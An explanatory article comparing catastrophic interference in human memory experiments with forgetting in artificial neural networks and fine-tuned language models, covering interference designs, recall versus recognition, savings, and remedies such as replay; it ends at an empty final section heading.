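# Catastrophic interference in human memory: what healthy people, people with amnesia and artificial networks lose when they learn something new

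## What would count as catastrophic interference in a person?

Catastrophic interference, or catastrophic forgetting, is the abrupt and near-total loss of earlier learning caused by new learning. The term comes from research on artificial neural networks, which are computer programs that learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units. After training on new material, a network could lose almost at once what it had learned before. People also forget when they learn something new. For example, someone who has typed a new e-mail password for a year may be unable to recall the old one. That person cannot easily tell whether the old password is gone from memory or is still there but cannot be recalled.

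In *Passwords Usage and Human Memory Limitations* (2012), 189 people, 72% of the sample, said they had forgotten passwords or mixed them up. Someone who types an old password by mistake must still have some memory of it. Science News' *Old memories interfere with remembering new ones* describes an experiment in which Brice Kuhl and colleagues looked for traces of such memories in the brain. They taught 24 undergraduates to link a word with a picture, swapped the picture for another, and then asked what kind of picture the newer one was. Faces, scenes and objects evoke different patterns of brain activity, so the researchers could gauge the two memories separately. Traces of the old picture appeared even when a student correctly reported the new one. A correct new answer is therefore no evidence that the old memory has gone, although the experiment does not show what happens to a password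 that its owner stopped using ten years ago.

By 1999, neural network researchers assumed that natural cognitive systems, including humans, forget gradually and that new learning rarely wipes out earlier learning. Whether this is true depends partly on what counts as an exception.

The claim matters most for declarative memory, which is memory for facts and events that a person can consciously report. Most rapid learning of this kind needs the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe. Damage to the hippocampus and the cortex around it, together called the medial temporal lobe, can cause amnesia, a severe and lasting difficulty forming new declarative memories. Allen (2018) explains in *Classic and recent advances in understanding amnesia* that people with the condition may retain very little after half a minute of distraction, while their language stays largely intact and they can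 still learn new motor skills. One theory holds that the hippocampus protects older knowledge from new learning. If so, people with amnesia should be the most likely to forget the way artificial networks do. Many of them have also lost memories from before their injury, but the damage itself caused that loss, so it is not interference.

### Two answers to one cue

Catastrophic interference would be an extreme form of retroactive interference, in which new learning makes earlier learning harder to remember, as when learning a new password makes it harder to recall the old one. In proactive interference, earlier learning makes new learning harder to acquire or remember, as when someone keeps typing the old password after changing it.

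Psychologists often study both with the A–B, A–C design. Learners first pair a set of cues (A) with one set of responses (B), and then pair the same cues with another set (C). A small invented list shows the arrangement:

| Cue (A) | First response (B) | Second response (C) |
|---|---|---|
| lantern | river | cousin |
| pepper | violin | harbour |
| ladder | orange | doctor |
| needle | castle | bishop |

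Everyone learns the B words. One group then learns the C words, while a control group rests or does something unrelated for the same length of time. At the end, everyone sees the cues again and tries to give the B words. If the group that learned the C words does worse than the control group, the difference is retroactive interference. The shared cues create overlap, the degree to which two memories share cues, features or active units. Overlap affects recall. MacLeod's *Interference theory* describes a 1920 experiment in which people who had studied four-digit numbers recalled them much worse after studying more numbers than after reading prose or studying poetry.

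The number of words learners may give on the final test also matters. If they may give only one per cue, the answer "cousin" shows that the C word now comes to mind first, but not whether they still remember "river". Barnes and Underwood dealt with this in 1959 by asking for both words.

### Erased or out of reach

A learner who has every chance to say "river" and cannot may have lost the stored memory, which is erasure, or may still have it but be unable to reach it with the cues at hand, which is a failure of retrieval. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) drew this distinction in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words* and devised an experiment to demonstrate it. They played word lists to 929 high-school students in the Toronto area, with a category name before each word or group of words, such as "weapons" before "bomb" and "cannon". Half the students then recalled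 the words with the category names in front of them, and half had only numbered blank lines.

On a list of 48 words from 48 categories, students given the category names recalled an average of 19.8 more words (126%) than students given blank lines. Guessing could explain little of this, because the chance that a category name would bring a list word to mind by free association averaged 6.5%. The students given blank lines then took a second test with the category names, and they recalled significantly more than before on eight of the nine lists. The extra words must have been stored in memory during the first test, even though the students failed to recall them then.

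Research on mice gives reason to take both possibilities seriously. It focuses on engram cells, the neurons that were active during learning and help store the memory. According to *Natural forgetting reversibly modulates engram expression* (2024), stimulating these cells with light helped mice recall an object, and forgetting may be a switch from an accessible to an inaccessible state. But Guskjolen and Cembrowski (2023), in *Engram neurons*, argue that the information is lost once the connections among these cells have changed enough. Interference may cause such changes. In *Contamination of Engram Coactivity Networks During Forgetting*, An, Yang and Wang (2026) let mice explore something new after they had learned where an object stood. The exploration made the mice forget the location and reorganised the network of cells that held the memory, but only if it happened within a limited period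 after learning.

Researchers cannot ordinarily stimulate the cells involved in a particular memory in a healthy volunteer, so they have to infer forgetting from a failed attempt to remember. *Default mode network connectivity predicts individual differences in long-term forgetting* (2025) favours degraded storage as the explanation for such failures, but notes that researchers still disagree about the stage at which they occur.

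### Recall, recognition and relearning

In a recall test, the learner is given "lantern" and must produce "river". Success is good evidence that the memory survived, but failure could mean either that the memory was erased or that the learner couldn't retrieve it.

A recognition test presents "lantern" with several words, and the learner picks the one it was paired with. The test works best when all the options come from the same list (river, violin, orange and castle), because the learner cannot choose a word merely because it looks familiar. Someone who fails to recall "river" but reliably picks it out has kept some link between the two words. It is harder to say how much of the link remains, because recall and recognition make different demands. Tulving and Pearlstone warned that recall requires a person to reproduce the whole word, whereas a recognition test supplies it, so comparing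 the two only partly answers the question about storage.

Interference often looks milder on recognition tests. MacLeod reports that Heine, in extensive experiments published in 1914, found retroactive interference in recall but never in recognition, though Peixotto found it in recognition in 1947. People with amnesia also tend to do relatively better on recognition than on recall. Allen cautions against reading too much into this, because recall is harder for healthy people too.

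A relearning test can detect memories that a recognition test misses. The learner restudies the forgotten material, and the experimenter checks whether it is learned faster than similar new material. Any such advantage is called savings and is a sign that something was kept. One way to make the comparison fair is to shuffle some of the old word pairs, so that all the words are equally familiar and only the links differ. The learner might restudy "lantern–river" and "ladder–orange" unchanged, along with the shuffled pairs "pepper–castle" and "needle–violin". Groninger and Groninger (1980), in *A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures*, used a procedure of this kind to test number–word pairs that students could neither recall nor recognise after two to four weeks. After one more look, the students recalled 38.3% of the unchanged pairs and 25.3% of the shuffled ones, so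 failing a recognition test does not prove that a memory has been erased.

Savings prove that some of a memory survived, but a lack of savings does not prove that it was erased, because what remains may be too faint for one round of restudy to reveal. In an A–B, A–C experiment, the learner also has to relearn "river" despite proactive interference from "cousin", which can cancel out a real advantage. In *Two case studies of very long-term retention*, Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues (2021) call the idea that undisturbed memories are permanent "probably untestable", since retrieval after a long time can fail for many reasons, especially a change of context. Erasure is hard to prove for the same reason, and an experimenter can only rule out the other explanations one at a time.

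### Three criteria

For a case of human forgetting to count as catastrophic interference in a strict sense, it should meet three criteria:

1. The loss is abrupt, and it brings people down to the level of those who never learned the material.
2. A control group without the new learning does not suffer the same loss, which shows that the new learning caused it.
3. Recognition tests, a delay and relearning all fail to bring the memory back.

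Abruptness matters because a slow decline over months of new learning is ordinary forgetting, even if little is left at the end. The control group matters most in studies of amnesia, where people may lose new material within minutes whatever they do next. Delay is on the list because memories sometimes recover with time. MacLeod describes a 1954 experiment by Briggs in which first-list responses faded while people learned a second list and partly returned afterwards. Requiring relearning to fail is strict, because even some networks that seem to have lost everything relearn it quickly. A human case could therefore not meet this criterion and still resemble what happens in a network.

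Researchers have used the term more loosely. Brashers-Krug, Shadmehr and Todorov (1995), in *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning*, used it for a loss of motor learning. They had people guide a cursor with a robot arm that pushed their hand off course. Twelve people learned to compensate for one pattern of forces and immediately afterwards learned the opposite pattern. When they returned to the original pattern the next day, they retained significantly less of what they had learned than twelve controls who had never encountered the opposite one.

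The experiment had the right control group, and the second day's learning curve was only slightly better than the first day's, which suggests a large loss. But the statistical test showed only that one group had kept less than the other, which is true of any retroactive interference. The habits acquired with the opposite forces could also have masked savings, and Brashers-Krug and colleagues left open whether the failure was in storage or retrieval. In a further experiment, longer practice and a day's gap before the opposite forces removed the effect. The skill was also a motor one, of the kind that people with amnesia can still acquire, so the result may not apply to facts and events.

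### Chance level and the floor

People who never learned the material rarely score zero. On a multiple-choice test with four options, someone who guesses at random will be right 25% of the time on average, which is called the chance level. Guessers can do better than this if some options look implausible. People can also do worse. If "cousin" is among the options for "lantern", those who have just learned the C words may choose it and score below 25% even though they haven't forgotten "river". It is therefore safer to compare scores with those of a group who took the same test without ever seeing the first list than with the calculated chance level.

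When material is weakly learned, a small drop in score is enough to reach chance. Suppose a person knows a proportion *p* of the answers and guesses the rest among four options. The expected score is then *p* + (1 − *p*)/4, and chance is 25%. Someone who knows 20% of the answers will score about 40%, which is 15 percentage points above chance, while someone who knows 93% will score about 95%, which is 70 points above it.

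Partial losses are also easy to mistake for total ones when scores are low. If the person who knew 20% of the answers forgets half of them, the expected score falls to 32.5%, or 6.5 right out of 20 questions. Pure guessing gives an average of 5 out of 20, and scores typically vary by about two either way. With only one patient or a handful, an experimenter could not reliably tell partial loss from total loss.

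When scores come close to the lowest level a test can register, further losses no longer show, and groups that have lost very different amounts look the same. This is called a floor effect. Because of it, a report that people "fell to chance" is hard to interpret without their starting score. A drop from 40% to 25% may be the ordinary fading of a few fragile memories, but a drop from 95% to 25% after a short spell of new learning would be hard to explain that way.

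## Why do artificial networks lose earlier learning?

In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught an artificial network to add and found that it lost its ability to answer earlier sums as it learned new ones. They named the effect catastrophic interference. They first trained the network on 17 "ones" facts, the single-digit sums that include a 1, until it answered them all correctly. They then trained it on 17 "twos" facts, testing it on the ones after each run through the new set. Correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five runs and to 1% after ten. By the fifteenth run, the network could not answer any of them.

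The original network's score on the ones fell immediately, to 57% after one run through the twos and 30% after two, according to *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989). Hetherington and Seidenberg built a copy of the network and saw much the same thing. With 16 sums in each set, the copy's average on the ones fell from 16 correct to 8.6 after one run through the twos and to 2.8 after five. In the original experiment, 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 belonged to both sets, and the network at first got worse even at these, although it was still practising them.

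The network had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. A sum such as 1 + 3 switched on a pattern of input units, and activity spread through the hidden units to the output units, whose pattern gave the answer. Each connection had a weight, a number that set how strongly one unit affected the next. After every sum, a procedure called backpropagation compared the output with the right answer and adjusted the weights to reduce the error. All the sums used the same connections, so learning the twos meant changing the weights that stored the ones.

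This loss meets the first two criteria for catastrophic interference. It was abrupt, and the new learning must have caused it, because a network's weights change only during training. We cannot tell from the scores alone whether some trace of the ones survived.

McCloskey and Cohen also put a network through the A–B, A–C design. Its input specified both the cue and the list, which was enough information to tell the lists apart. People in Barnes and Underwood's 1959 experiment could still give about half of the B words after learning the C words. The network lost nearly all of its B responses before it gave a single correct C response, and when it was tested on B, its output tended to be closer to C. The network learned both lists when McCloskey and Cohen mixed them in training. Adding hidden units, changing the speed of learning, giving the network extra practice on the first list and freezing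 some of its connections did not solve the problem.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found a similar weakness in networks trained to recognise items. These networks learned to reproduce each item at the output, and a good reproduction counted as recognition. When they were trained on items one after another, they rapidly forgot even well-learned ones. More training could also make them worse at telling old items from new ones, which does not usually happen in people. The networks probably got worse because, with enough practice at copying, a network can copy almost any item, including one it has never seen.

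### Two lessons for one unit

A network with a single output unit is enough to show how new learning damages old. The unit multiplies each number in the input *x* by the matching weight in *w* and adds the products. This sum is called the dot product, written *w* · *x*. If two lists contain only ones and zeros, their dot product is the number of features they share, meaning the positions where both have a one.

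Suppose the unit now trains on a new input. The error *e* is the target minus the current output. The usual learning rule changes each weight by the learning rate *η*, times the error, times the value of that input, so the weights become *w* + *η e x*(new). The unit's response to the old input then becomes

(*w* + *η e x*(new)) · *x*(old) = *w* · *x*(old) + *η e* (*x*(new) · *x*(old)).

One training step on a new input changes the network's output for an old input by the learning rate × the error on the new input × the dot product of the two inputs. The dot product causes the interference. It is zero when the inputs have no features in common, so the old output doesn't change, but when they overlap, every correction to the new output also changes the old one.

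For example, let the old input be (1, 1, 0) with a target of 1, and the new input be (1, 0, 1) with a target of −1. They share the first feature. The unit starts with all its weights at zero and trains on each input in turn until it gets that one right:

| Stage | Weights | Output for old input (target 1) | Output for new input (target −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
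| After the old input | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| After the new input | (−0.25, 0.5, −0.75) | 0.25 | −1 |
| A solution to both | (0, 1, −1) | 1 | −1 |

After the first lesson, the unit already gives 0.5 for the new input because of the shared feature. This output has to fall by 1.5 to reach −1. The rule splits the change equally between the two active features, so the shared weight falls by 0.75 and the output for the old input falls from 1 to 0.25. A lower learning rate would not help, since the unit would take more steps to reach the same weights.

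A new lesson does more damage when its input shares more features with the old one. Suppose each input has three shared features and one of its own. After the first lesson, the unit's output for the new input is 0.75, which is 1.75 above the target of −1. Each of the four active weights has to fall by about 0.44, and three of them also contribute to the old output, which drops from 1 to about −0.31. If a positive output means "yes" and a negative one means "no", the old answer has changed from "yes" to "no". In general, when the inputs share a proportion *s* of their active features, the old output ends at 1 − *s* − *s*², which is negative once *s* passes about 0.62.

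The overlap was even greater in the addition network. Hetherington and Seidenberg explain that three neighbouring input units stood for each digit, and that consecutive digits shared two of the three. The sums 1 + 4 and 2 + 4 each switched on seven input units, including one for the plus sign, and shared six of them. The patterns for the answers, 5 and 6, were also nearly the same, so a small change in the output could turn one into the other.

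The formula is exact only for a single layer of weights. In a network with hidden units, the most important overlap is between patterns of hidden activity, which training also changes. But the same two quantities still seem to be important. In *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, a workshop summary, French reported that forgetting was worst when high overlap in the hidden layer combined with a large output error.

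### Order, not capacity

The last row of the table shows that the unit can give both answers with the weights (0, 1, −1). These weights cancel the effect of the shared feature, so the output depends only on the two features that distinguish the inputs. Training on one input at a time missed this solution because training on the second input did not penalise errors on the first.

Alternating between the old and new inputs fixes the problem. If the unit retrains on the old input and then on the new one, the old output ends at 0.81 instead of 0.25. Another round brings it to 0.95, and the weights approach (0, 1, −1). This is a simple form of interleaved learning, which mixes old and new material instead of teaching each in a separate block. It also explains why McCloskey and Cohen's networks could learn both lists together but not one after the other.

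*Forgetting Is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learner can adapt without forgetting if it updates its beliefs by exact Bayesian inference, weighing each new observation against everything it already believes. Ordinary training adjusts a network to reduce its error on the current example, without weighing that example against what the network learned earlier.

Hetherington and Seidenberg objected that teaching arithmetic in strict blocks is unusual, since children's practice sheets mix new problems with familiar problems. They trained the addition network in five overlapping stages, gradually adding the twos, threes, fours and fives while phasing out earlier sets. Performance on the ones dipped slightly with each new set and then recovered. The network stopped practising the ones after the fourth stage. Thirty-five runs later, after 2,730 trials on other problems,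 it still answered 91% of them correctly.

That result makes the arithmetic experiment a poor guide to how children forget sums. It is a weaker objection to the A–B, A–C simulation and Ratcliff's results, because people in memory experiments do study one list and then another. Hetherington and Seidenberg acknowledged this for recognition experiments, in which people see simple, unrelated items in strict order and have little time to rehearse them.

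### What relearning reveals

Hetherington and Seidenberg used a savings test to find out whether the network had really lost the ones. They trained it on the ones and then the twos, as before, and then on a mixture of the ones and the threes, a new set included for comparison.

Correct answers on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% after three runs and to 97.5% after five. The network did about as well on the threes over those five runs, so most of the quick recovery must reflect how fast it could by then learn any addition facts, rather than memory of the ones. The ones showed an advantage only over a longer stretch, with significantly fewer errors than the threes across the first 25 runs. The two sets were equally difficult for an untrained network, so this advantage came from earlier practice. The network had kept some of what it learned about the ones, but too little to make a difference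 in the first few runs.

A second example shows faster recovery but doesn't include this kind of comparison. Hetherington and Seidenberg took a network that had learned to pronounce 2,897 one-syllable words and gave it 20 extra trials on "pint". Its pronunciation of "tint" got worse, because the two words look alike but do not rhyme. After two more trials on "tint", its error on that word was lower than before the training on "pint".

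Researchers later found that some forgetting in networks was deeper than this, and they began to report both how many answers a network got right and how long it took to relearn the rest. The one-unit example shows how savings can disappear. When the inputs share three features out of four, the old output ends at −0.31. That is farther from its target of 1 than the output of an untrained unit, which starts at 0, so relearning takes longer than learning from scratch. A relearning test on this unit would show no savings, even though the first lesson still affects its weights.

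### Early remedies

Most early remedies targeted one of the causes in the formula. French's "activation sharpening" made each item strongly activate only a few hidden units, so that different items overlapped less. It worked for small sets of items but ran out of distinct patterns for large ones. Less overlap can also make a network worse at generalising, because shared units let it apply what it learns about one thing to something similar. French's workshop summary includes simulations by Stephan Lewandowsky in which some ways of reducing overlap harmed generalisation and others left it intact.

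Another approach, which French also summarises, was to give the network relevant experience first. Phil Hetherington trained networks on many similar items before the test. Interference then almost disappeared, even when measured by savings, because the networks already had well-separated codes for the new items. This matters for comparisons with people because an adult who learns a word list already knows the language, whereas McCloskey and Cohen's addition network started with random weights.

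In 1995, Anthony Robins showed that a network could rehearse earlier learning without its old training examples. He fed it random inputs, recorded its outputs and mixed these input-output pairs with the new material. This roughly preserved the network's earlier behaviour, although rehearsing the real examples worked better. In 2017, James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced elastic weight consolidation, which estimates how much each weight matters to an earlier task and makes the important ones harder to change.

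### Lost knowledge or failed readout?

These methods reduced the problem but did not remove it. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), a review, says that modern deep networks "almost completely lack" the human ability to keep learning new things without losing old ones. But a deep network has many layers, and a fault in the last layer can ruin its answers even if the earlier layers are intact. This would be the network's equivalent of a retrieval failure.

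Trivedi and Melwani (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, argue that most forgetting is of this kind. They trained an image-recognition network on ten tasks in a row, each with ten categories of pictures, without returning to earlier tasks. Its accuracy on the first task fell from 54.8% to 0%. They then froze all the layers except the last and trained a new last layer on the pictures from the first task. Accuracy on that task rose to 41.5%, about 76% of the original figure.

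A network that guessed among the ten original categories would be right about 10% of the time, so the score of zero suggests that this network was naming categories from later tasks. The same kind of error can push people below chance on a recognition test. Such errors are weak evidence of what the network's earlier layers still hold.

This does not show that the network had kept 76% of what it knew about the first task, because the new last layer learned from the original training pictures, so some of the recovery was relearning. If the network was choosing among ten categories, it would have got 10% right by guessing, and the recovery above chance is about 70%. The paper elsewhere gives the network's original accuracy on the first task as 63%, which would lower the recovery to 66% even before allowing for guessing.

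A more serious difficulty is that the early layers of any image network learn to detect edges, textures and shapes, which are useful for almost any picture. Trivedi and Melwani found that a simple classifier using the first layer's activity reached 66.9% on the first task, well above the original network's accuracy. Training on the later tasks, which used other categories, had even made the early layers slightly more useful for the first task, and that improvement cannot be a surviving memory of the first task.

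A fair test would compare this network with another trained on the nine later tasks but never on the first. If both networks reached about 41% with a new last layer, this network would have kept nothing specific to the lost task. If it did much better than the other, the difference would be savings. Trivedi and Melwani's experiments do not include this comparison. They show that accuracy fell all the way to zero because of the last layer, but not how much of the learning in the other layers was erased.

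Sanati and colleagues similarly distinguish losing information from doing worse on a task. A learner can lose relevant knowledge without an immediate change in its score, and it can change its answers for good reasons without forgetting anything. They propose measuring forgetting by checking whether an update makes the learner's predictions about future data inconsistent with its earlier predictions. In a small network that learned to classify points in stages, forgetting by this measure rose sharply when the network switched tasks.

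### Forgetting in language models

Large language models first learn from huge amounts of text. Developers then train them further, or fine-tune them, to improve their performance on particular tasks, and this can damage abilities they already have. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting too, although the losses are often far from total.

*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures forgetting in three models with seven to eight billion weights, each of which learned a series of tasks. It uses backward transfer, the average change in a model's scores on earlier tasks between finishing each task and finishing the whole series. In the hardest case, backward transfer was −13.93 points. That loss is much smaller than the addition network's fall from 100% to zero, although an average can hide a much worse result on one task.

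The size of the loss depends greatly on the kind of training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate supplied answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods in Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion weights. The researchers trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then tested it on the other tasks and on mathematics and safety. Supervised fine-tuning caused larger losses across the models and tasks. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the task being trained, with no noticeable drop on the others.

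Chen and colleagues could not close the gap by lowering the learning rate in supervised training. The models forgot less, but they also learned less of the new task, even with more training. The one-unit example has the same trade-off. If training stopped halfway through the second lesson, the old output would still be about 0.63 instead of 0.25, but the new answer would be only half corrected.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of models with different settings and compared those that did equally well on the new task, so that differences in new learning could not explain the result. Reinforcement learning still preserved more of the old abilities than supervised training did. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised training came with large losses in other abilities.

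They then looked for something that would predict forgetting under either method. The best predictor was how far fine-tuning had moved the model's answers on the new task away from those it would have given before. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives an answer *y* the probability π₀(*y*) and the fine-tuned model gives it π(*y*), the divergence for one question is

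KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(*y*) log [π₀(*y*) / π(*y*)],

summed over all possible answers and then averaged over the questions in the new task. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability. In a small test network, this one number accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. In language models it accounted for 71%.

Shenfeld and colleagues used the small network to show why the training method affects how much is forgotten. The network had learned to classify pictures of clothing and handwritten digits, and they then trained it further on the digits alone. Its new task was to indicate whether a digit was even or odd by naming any digit of the same kind, so for a picture of a 4 it could answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Supervised training imposed an arbitrary choice among these answers. Reinforcement learning rewarded any of them, which let the network stay close to the answers it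 already favoured, and it forgot less about the clothing.

This benefit depended on the answers the network learned from, not on reinforcement learning itself. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels would move the network least from its existing answers and used them for supervised training. The network then forgot even less than it had with reinforcement learning. In another test, supervised training on answers from a reinforcement-trained model did as well as reinforcement learning. This fits the formula for the single unit, in which interference grows with the size of the error, because answers that a model is already likely to give require smaller corrections.

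Chen and colleagues also trace the difference to the model's use of its own answers, known as on-policy data. Answers collected once, before training began, did not protect earlier learning enough, but collecting fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting substantially. Shenfeld and colleagues found that methods using the model's own answers preserved more earlier learning whether or not they penalized wrong answers. Lai and colleagues had attributed reinforcement learning's advantage to those penalties.

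A simulation by Chen and colleagues suggests that the result also depends on how the model stores what it knows. They represented old knowledge and a new task as two separate humps on a probability curve. A model with only one hump had to move it from the old position towards the new one. It lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old hump under the equivalent of supervised training, and 0.70 under the equivalent of reinforcement learning. A model with two humps could move one and leave the other in place. The reinforcement version kept the old hump largely intact, while the supervised version lost 0.12. The simulation is far simpler than a language model, but its result agrees with the older finding that separate codes protect earlier learning.

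Rehearsal also still works. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* combines it with the newer idea by having the model rehearse its own answers to earlier tasks. With a replay budget of 10%, the worst loss shrank from 13.93 points to 0.65. With a budget of only 1%, it was 2.29 points, 46% less than with a well-tuned version of ordinary replay. These figures show how much loss a little rehearsal can prevent during new learning, but not how quickly a model would recover afterwards. A model that has already dropped 14 points might regain them after a handful of old examples, or it might need to learn the material from scratch. To find out, researchers would have to compare its relearning with that of a similar model that never learned the earlier tasks.

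## How much do healthy adults lose, and is it erased?

McCloskey and Cohen compared their network's forgetting with people's forgetting in an experiment that Barnes and Underwood published in 1959. *Short-Term Reductions in Retroactive Inhibition as a Function of Unreinforced Recall* (Delprato, 1968) describes the procedure. People learned eight pairs, each a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" and "regal", until they could go through the list once without a mistake. They then learned eight new adjectives for the same syllables. Different groups practised this second list for one, five, ten or twenty trials. Everyone then saw the eight syllables again and had four minutes to write down both adjectives for each.

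Groups that had more practice on the second list recalled more of its adjectives and fewer from the first list. The extra time spent practising did not explain the decline in first-list recall. After the longest practice, people usually recalled about half of the first list, or four adjectives out of eight, and McCloskey and Cohen used that half as their benchmark.

That is a large loss, but people who had never seen the first list would have scored close to zero, because they would have had to guess the adjectives. After learning similar lists, the network could give almost none of its first answers, while people could still give answers from both lists. But each person took the test only once, so the gradual curve comes from comparing groups, and the averages could hide individuals who forgot abruptly at different points. Practice also stopped at twenty trials, so these results don't show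 how much of the first list people would have remembered after a hundred.

People may lose less when the two lists have different cues. In *When Learning Disturbs Memory*, Sosic-Vasic, Hille and colleagues (2018) taught 30 German school students (average age 15) the Japanese translations of 12 German words. The students practised until they could recall 80% of them. In one experiment they later spent three minutes on 12 new pairs with different German words, and in the other they rested with their eyes closed. Learning the new pairs reduced recall of the old ones by up to 20%. It made no significant difference whether the second list came immediately or up to nine minutes later.

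The 20% figure is the largest drop, not the typical one, and the evidence for an effect was modest (*p* = 0.04). Five students missed at least one condition, and Sosic-Vasic and colleagues replaced their missing scores with group averages. Students may also have rehearsed the words while resting, despite instructions not to. The loss was smaller than in Barnes and Underwood's experiment, which fits the idea that shared cues increase interference, but the students also had much less time to practise the second list.

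### Competition or unlearning

In 1932, John McGeoch proposed that learning a second answer does not weaken the first. In his theory, "lantern" still leads to "river" as strongly as before, but it now leads to "cousin" as well. The two words compete only at recall, when the person either says the one more strongly linked to "lantern" or says nothing because the two block each other.

If competition explained all the forgetting, people who forgot more of the first list should also have given more wrong answers from the second. Melton and Irwin tested this in 1940 by giving people up to 40 trials on the second list. Delprato reports that the loss of the first list grew with practice and then levelled off. Wrong answers from the second list became more common and then much rarer, so they could not account for all the loss. Melton and Irwin attributed the rest to a "Factor X", which they suggested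 was unlearning, the weakening of the first association while a person learns the second. In this explanation, "river" still comes to mind during practice on the second list, but it is now a wrong answer, and its link to "lantern" weakens.

Unlearning resembles what happened to the shared weight in the one-unit network. A 1965 experiment by Postman, Keppel and Stark supports the comparison. People unlearned less when the two lists had different kinds of answers, such as letters in one and adjectives in the other. The old answers were presumably less likely to come to mind during the new learning, so there was less to correct. But different kinds of answers are also easier to keep apart at the test, so competition could explain the result too.

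Competition could even explain why wrong answers became rarer. People who have practised the second list many times know which words belong to it, so they may think of "cousin", silently reject it and run out of time before they reach "river". Underwood tested this by giving people eight seconds for each answer instead of the usual two. The extra time did not reduce the loss, which supported unlearning.

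Barnes and Underwood asked for both adjectives and gave people four minutes and room for two answers, so that they could write "river" without leaving out "cousin". If people still could not write "river", the association itself must have weakened. According to *A Model for Interference and Forgetting* (Mensink and Raaijmakers, 1988), most memory researchers came to accept this argument. But Barnes and Underwood did not conclude that the words had gone from memory. MacLeod explains that they compared the loss to extinction, in which an animal's tendency to make a response gradually weakens when the response no longer brings a reward, but the animal does not forget the response.

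Koppenaal (1963) and others found proactive interference on this test. Learning a first list made people worse at recalling the second, even when they were allowed to give both answers. Unlearning cannot explain this, because people learned nothing after the second list that could have weakened it. Either competition still affected a test designed to remove it, or some other process was involved.

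### How competition can survive the test

Mensink and Raaijmakers built a mathematical model that shows how competition could affect a test that asks for both answers. The model treats recall as a search. The cue and the person's current context bring up one stored memory at a time. The chance that it is the B memory depends on its strength, *S*(B), relative to the strength of everything else the search might bring up:

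P(B) = *S*(B) / [*S*(B) + *S*(C) + *S*(other)]

Practising the second list raises *S*(C), so the B memory comes up less often even if *S*(B) never changes. People give up on a cue after a certain number of tries. After giving one answer, they get a fresh set of tries for the other, but the C memory can keep coming up instead of the B memory.

For example, suppose that the B memory has a strength of 4, that unrelated memories have a combined strength of 1, and that people make up to four tries and can always produce a word once its memory comes up. Without a second list, they will find "river" 99.8% of the time. If "cousin" also has a strength of 4, they will still find "river" 95% of the time, including the extra tries they get after finding "cousin". If further practice raises the strength of "cousin" to 16, the figure falls to 66%. About a third of the B words now seem to be lost, although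 their memories are as strong as before.

The full model has a second step, in which people may find a memory but fail to reconstruct the word from it. With that step, the model reproduced the pattern in Barnes and Underwood's results without any unlearning. Mensink and Raaijmakers aimed to match the direction of the results, not the exact scores. The 1959 experiment therefore does not prove unlearning, although unlearning may still happen.

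Another way to look for unlearning is to check which words people lose. If people recall the C word for 80% of the cues and the B word for 50%, and the two are independent, they should recall both words for 40% of the cues. But if learning "cousin" weakens "river", people should recall B words more often for the cues whose C words they failed to learn, and so recall both words for fewer than 40%.

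Greeno, James and DaPolito (1971), in *A Cognitive Interpretation of Negative Transfer and Forgetting of Paired Associates*, reported that recall of the two words was independent. They proposed that people store each pair as a unit and develop a system for retrieving the pairs from their cues. In their account, when a second list reuses the cues, people need a new retrieval system, which suppresses or partly breaks down the old one. They saw "no compelling reasons" to assume that the stored pairs themselves are lost.

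Postman and Underwood disputed this use of independence in 1973. People with good memories tend to recall both words and people with poor memories neither, which can hide a tendency for one word to displace the other. Differences between the word pairs can have the opposite effect. Mensink and Raaijmakers simulated such differences, and their model produced small positive and negative correlations even though learning a C word never weakened a B word. Independence is therefore evidence against a strong form of unlearning, in which each new answer damages the old one, but it cannot rule out a weaker form.

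### Matching and recognition

In a 1964 paper, Barnes, by then publishing as McGovern, used a matching test to look for damage to the associations. People received all the syllables and adjectives from the first list and had to pair them up. They did not need to recall any adjectives, so a poor score pointed to a problem with the associations. She predicted that the associations would suffer when the second list reused the syllables, and Delprato reports that her results largely agreed. In 1968, Garskof also found that people did worse at matching the first list the more they had practised the second. These results are some of the best evidence for unlearning.

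In 1969, Postman and Stark reported a different result from recognition tests. People saw a cue with four possible answers and had to choose the one from the first list. They did about equally well whether the second list had paired the same cues with new answers or consisted of entirely new pairs. Mensink and Raaijmakers say that this surprised most researchers and "severely undermined" the case for unlearning.

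People did noticeably worse only when the second list re-paired the old cues and answers so that, for example, "lantern" now went with "violin" and "pepper" with "river". Even then, much of the difficulty seems to have come from confusing the two lists. Anderson and Watts found in 1971 that people could often recognise the two words that had gone with a cue but could not tell which belonged to which list.

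The recognition results are consistent with some harm to the associations. Scores were consistently a little lower when the second list reused the cues, although the difference was usually not statistically significant. The difference was larger when people had learned the lists by recalling the answers rather than by recognising them. A weakened link may be enough to pick out the right word from four, so people could score well despite some loss.

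The model may explain why recall and recognition can differ so much. With the same settings for both tests, it predicts that people will recall 5.03 of eight first-list words after learning unrelated pairs, but only 2.11 after learning new answers to the same cues. For recognition, it predicts scores of 6.80 and 6.47 out of seven. Seeing "river" next to "lantern" directs the search towards the right memory, so "cousin" interferes much less.

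### Delay, further attempts and relearning

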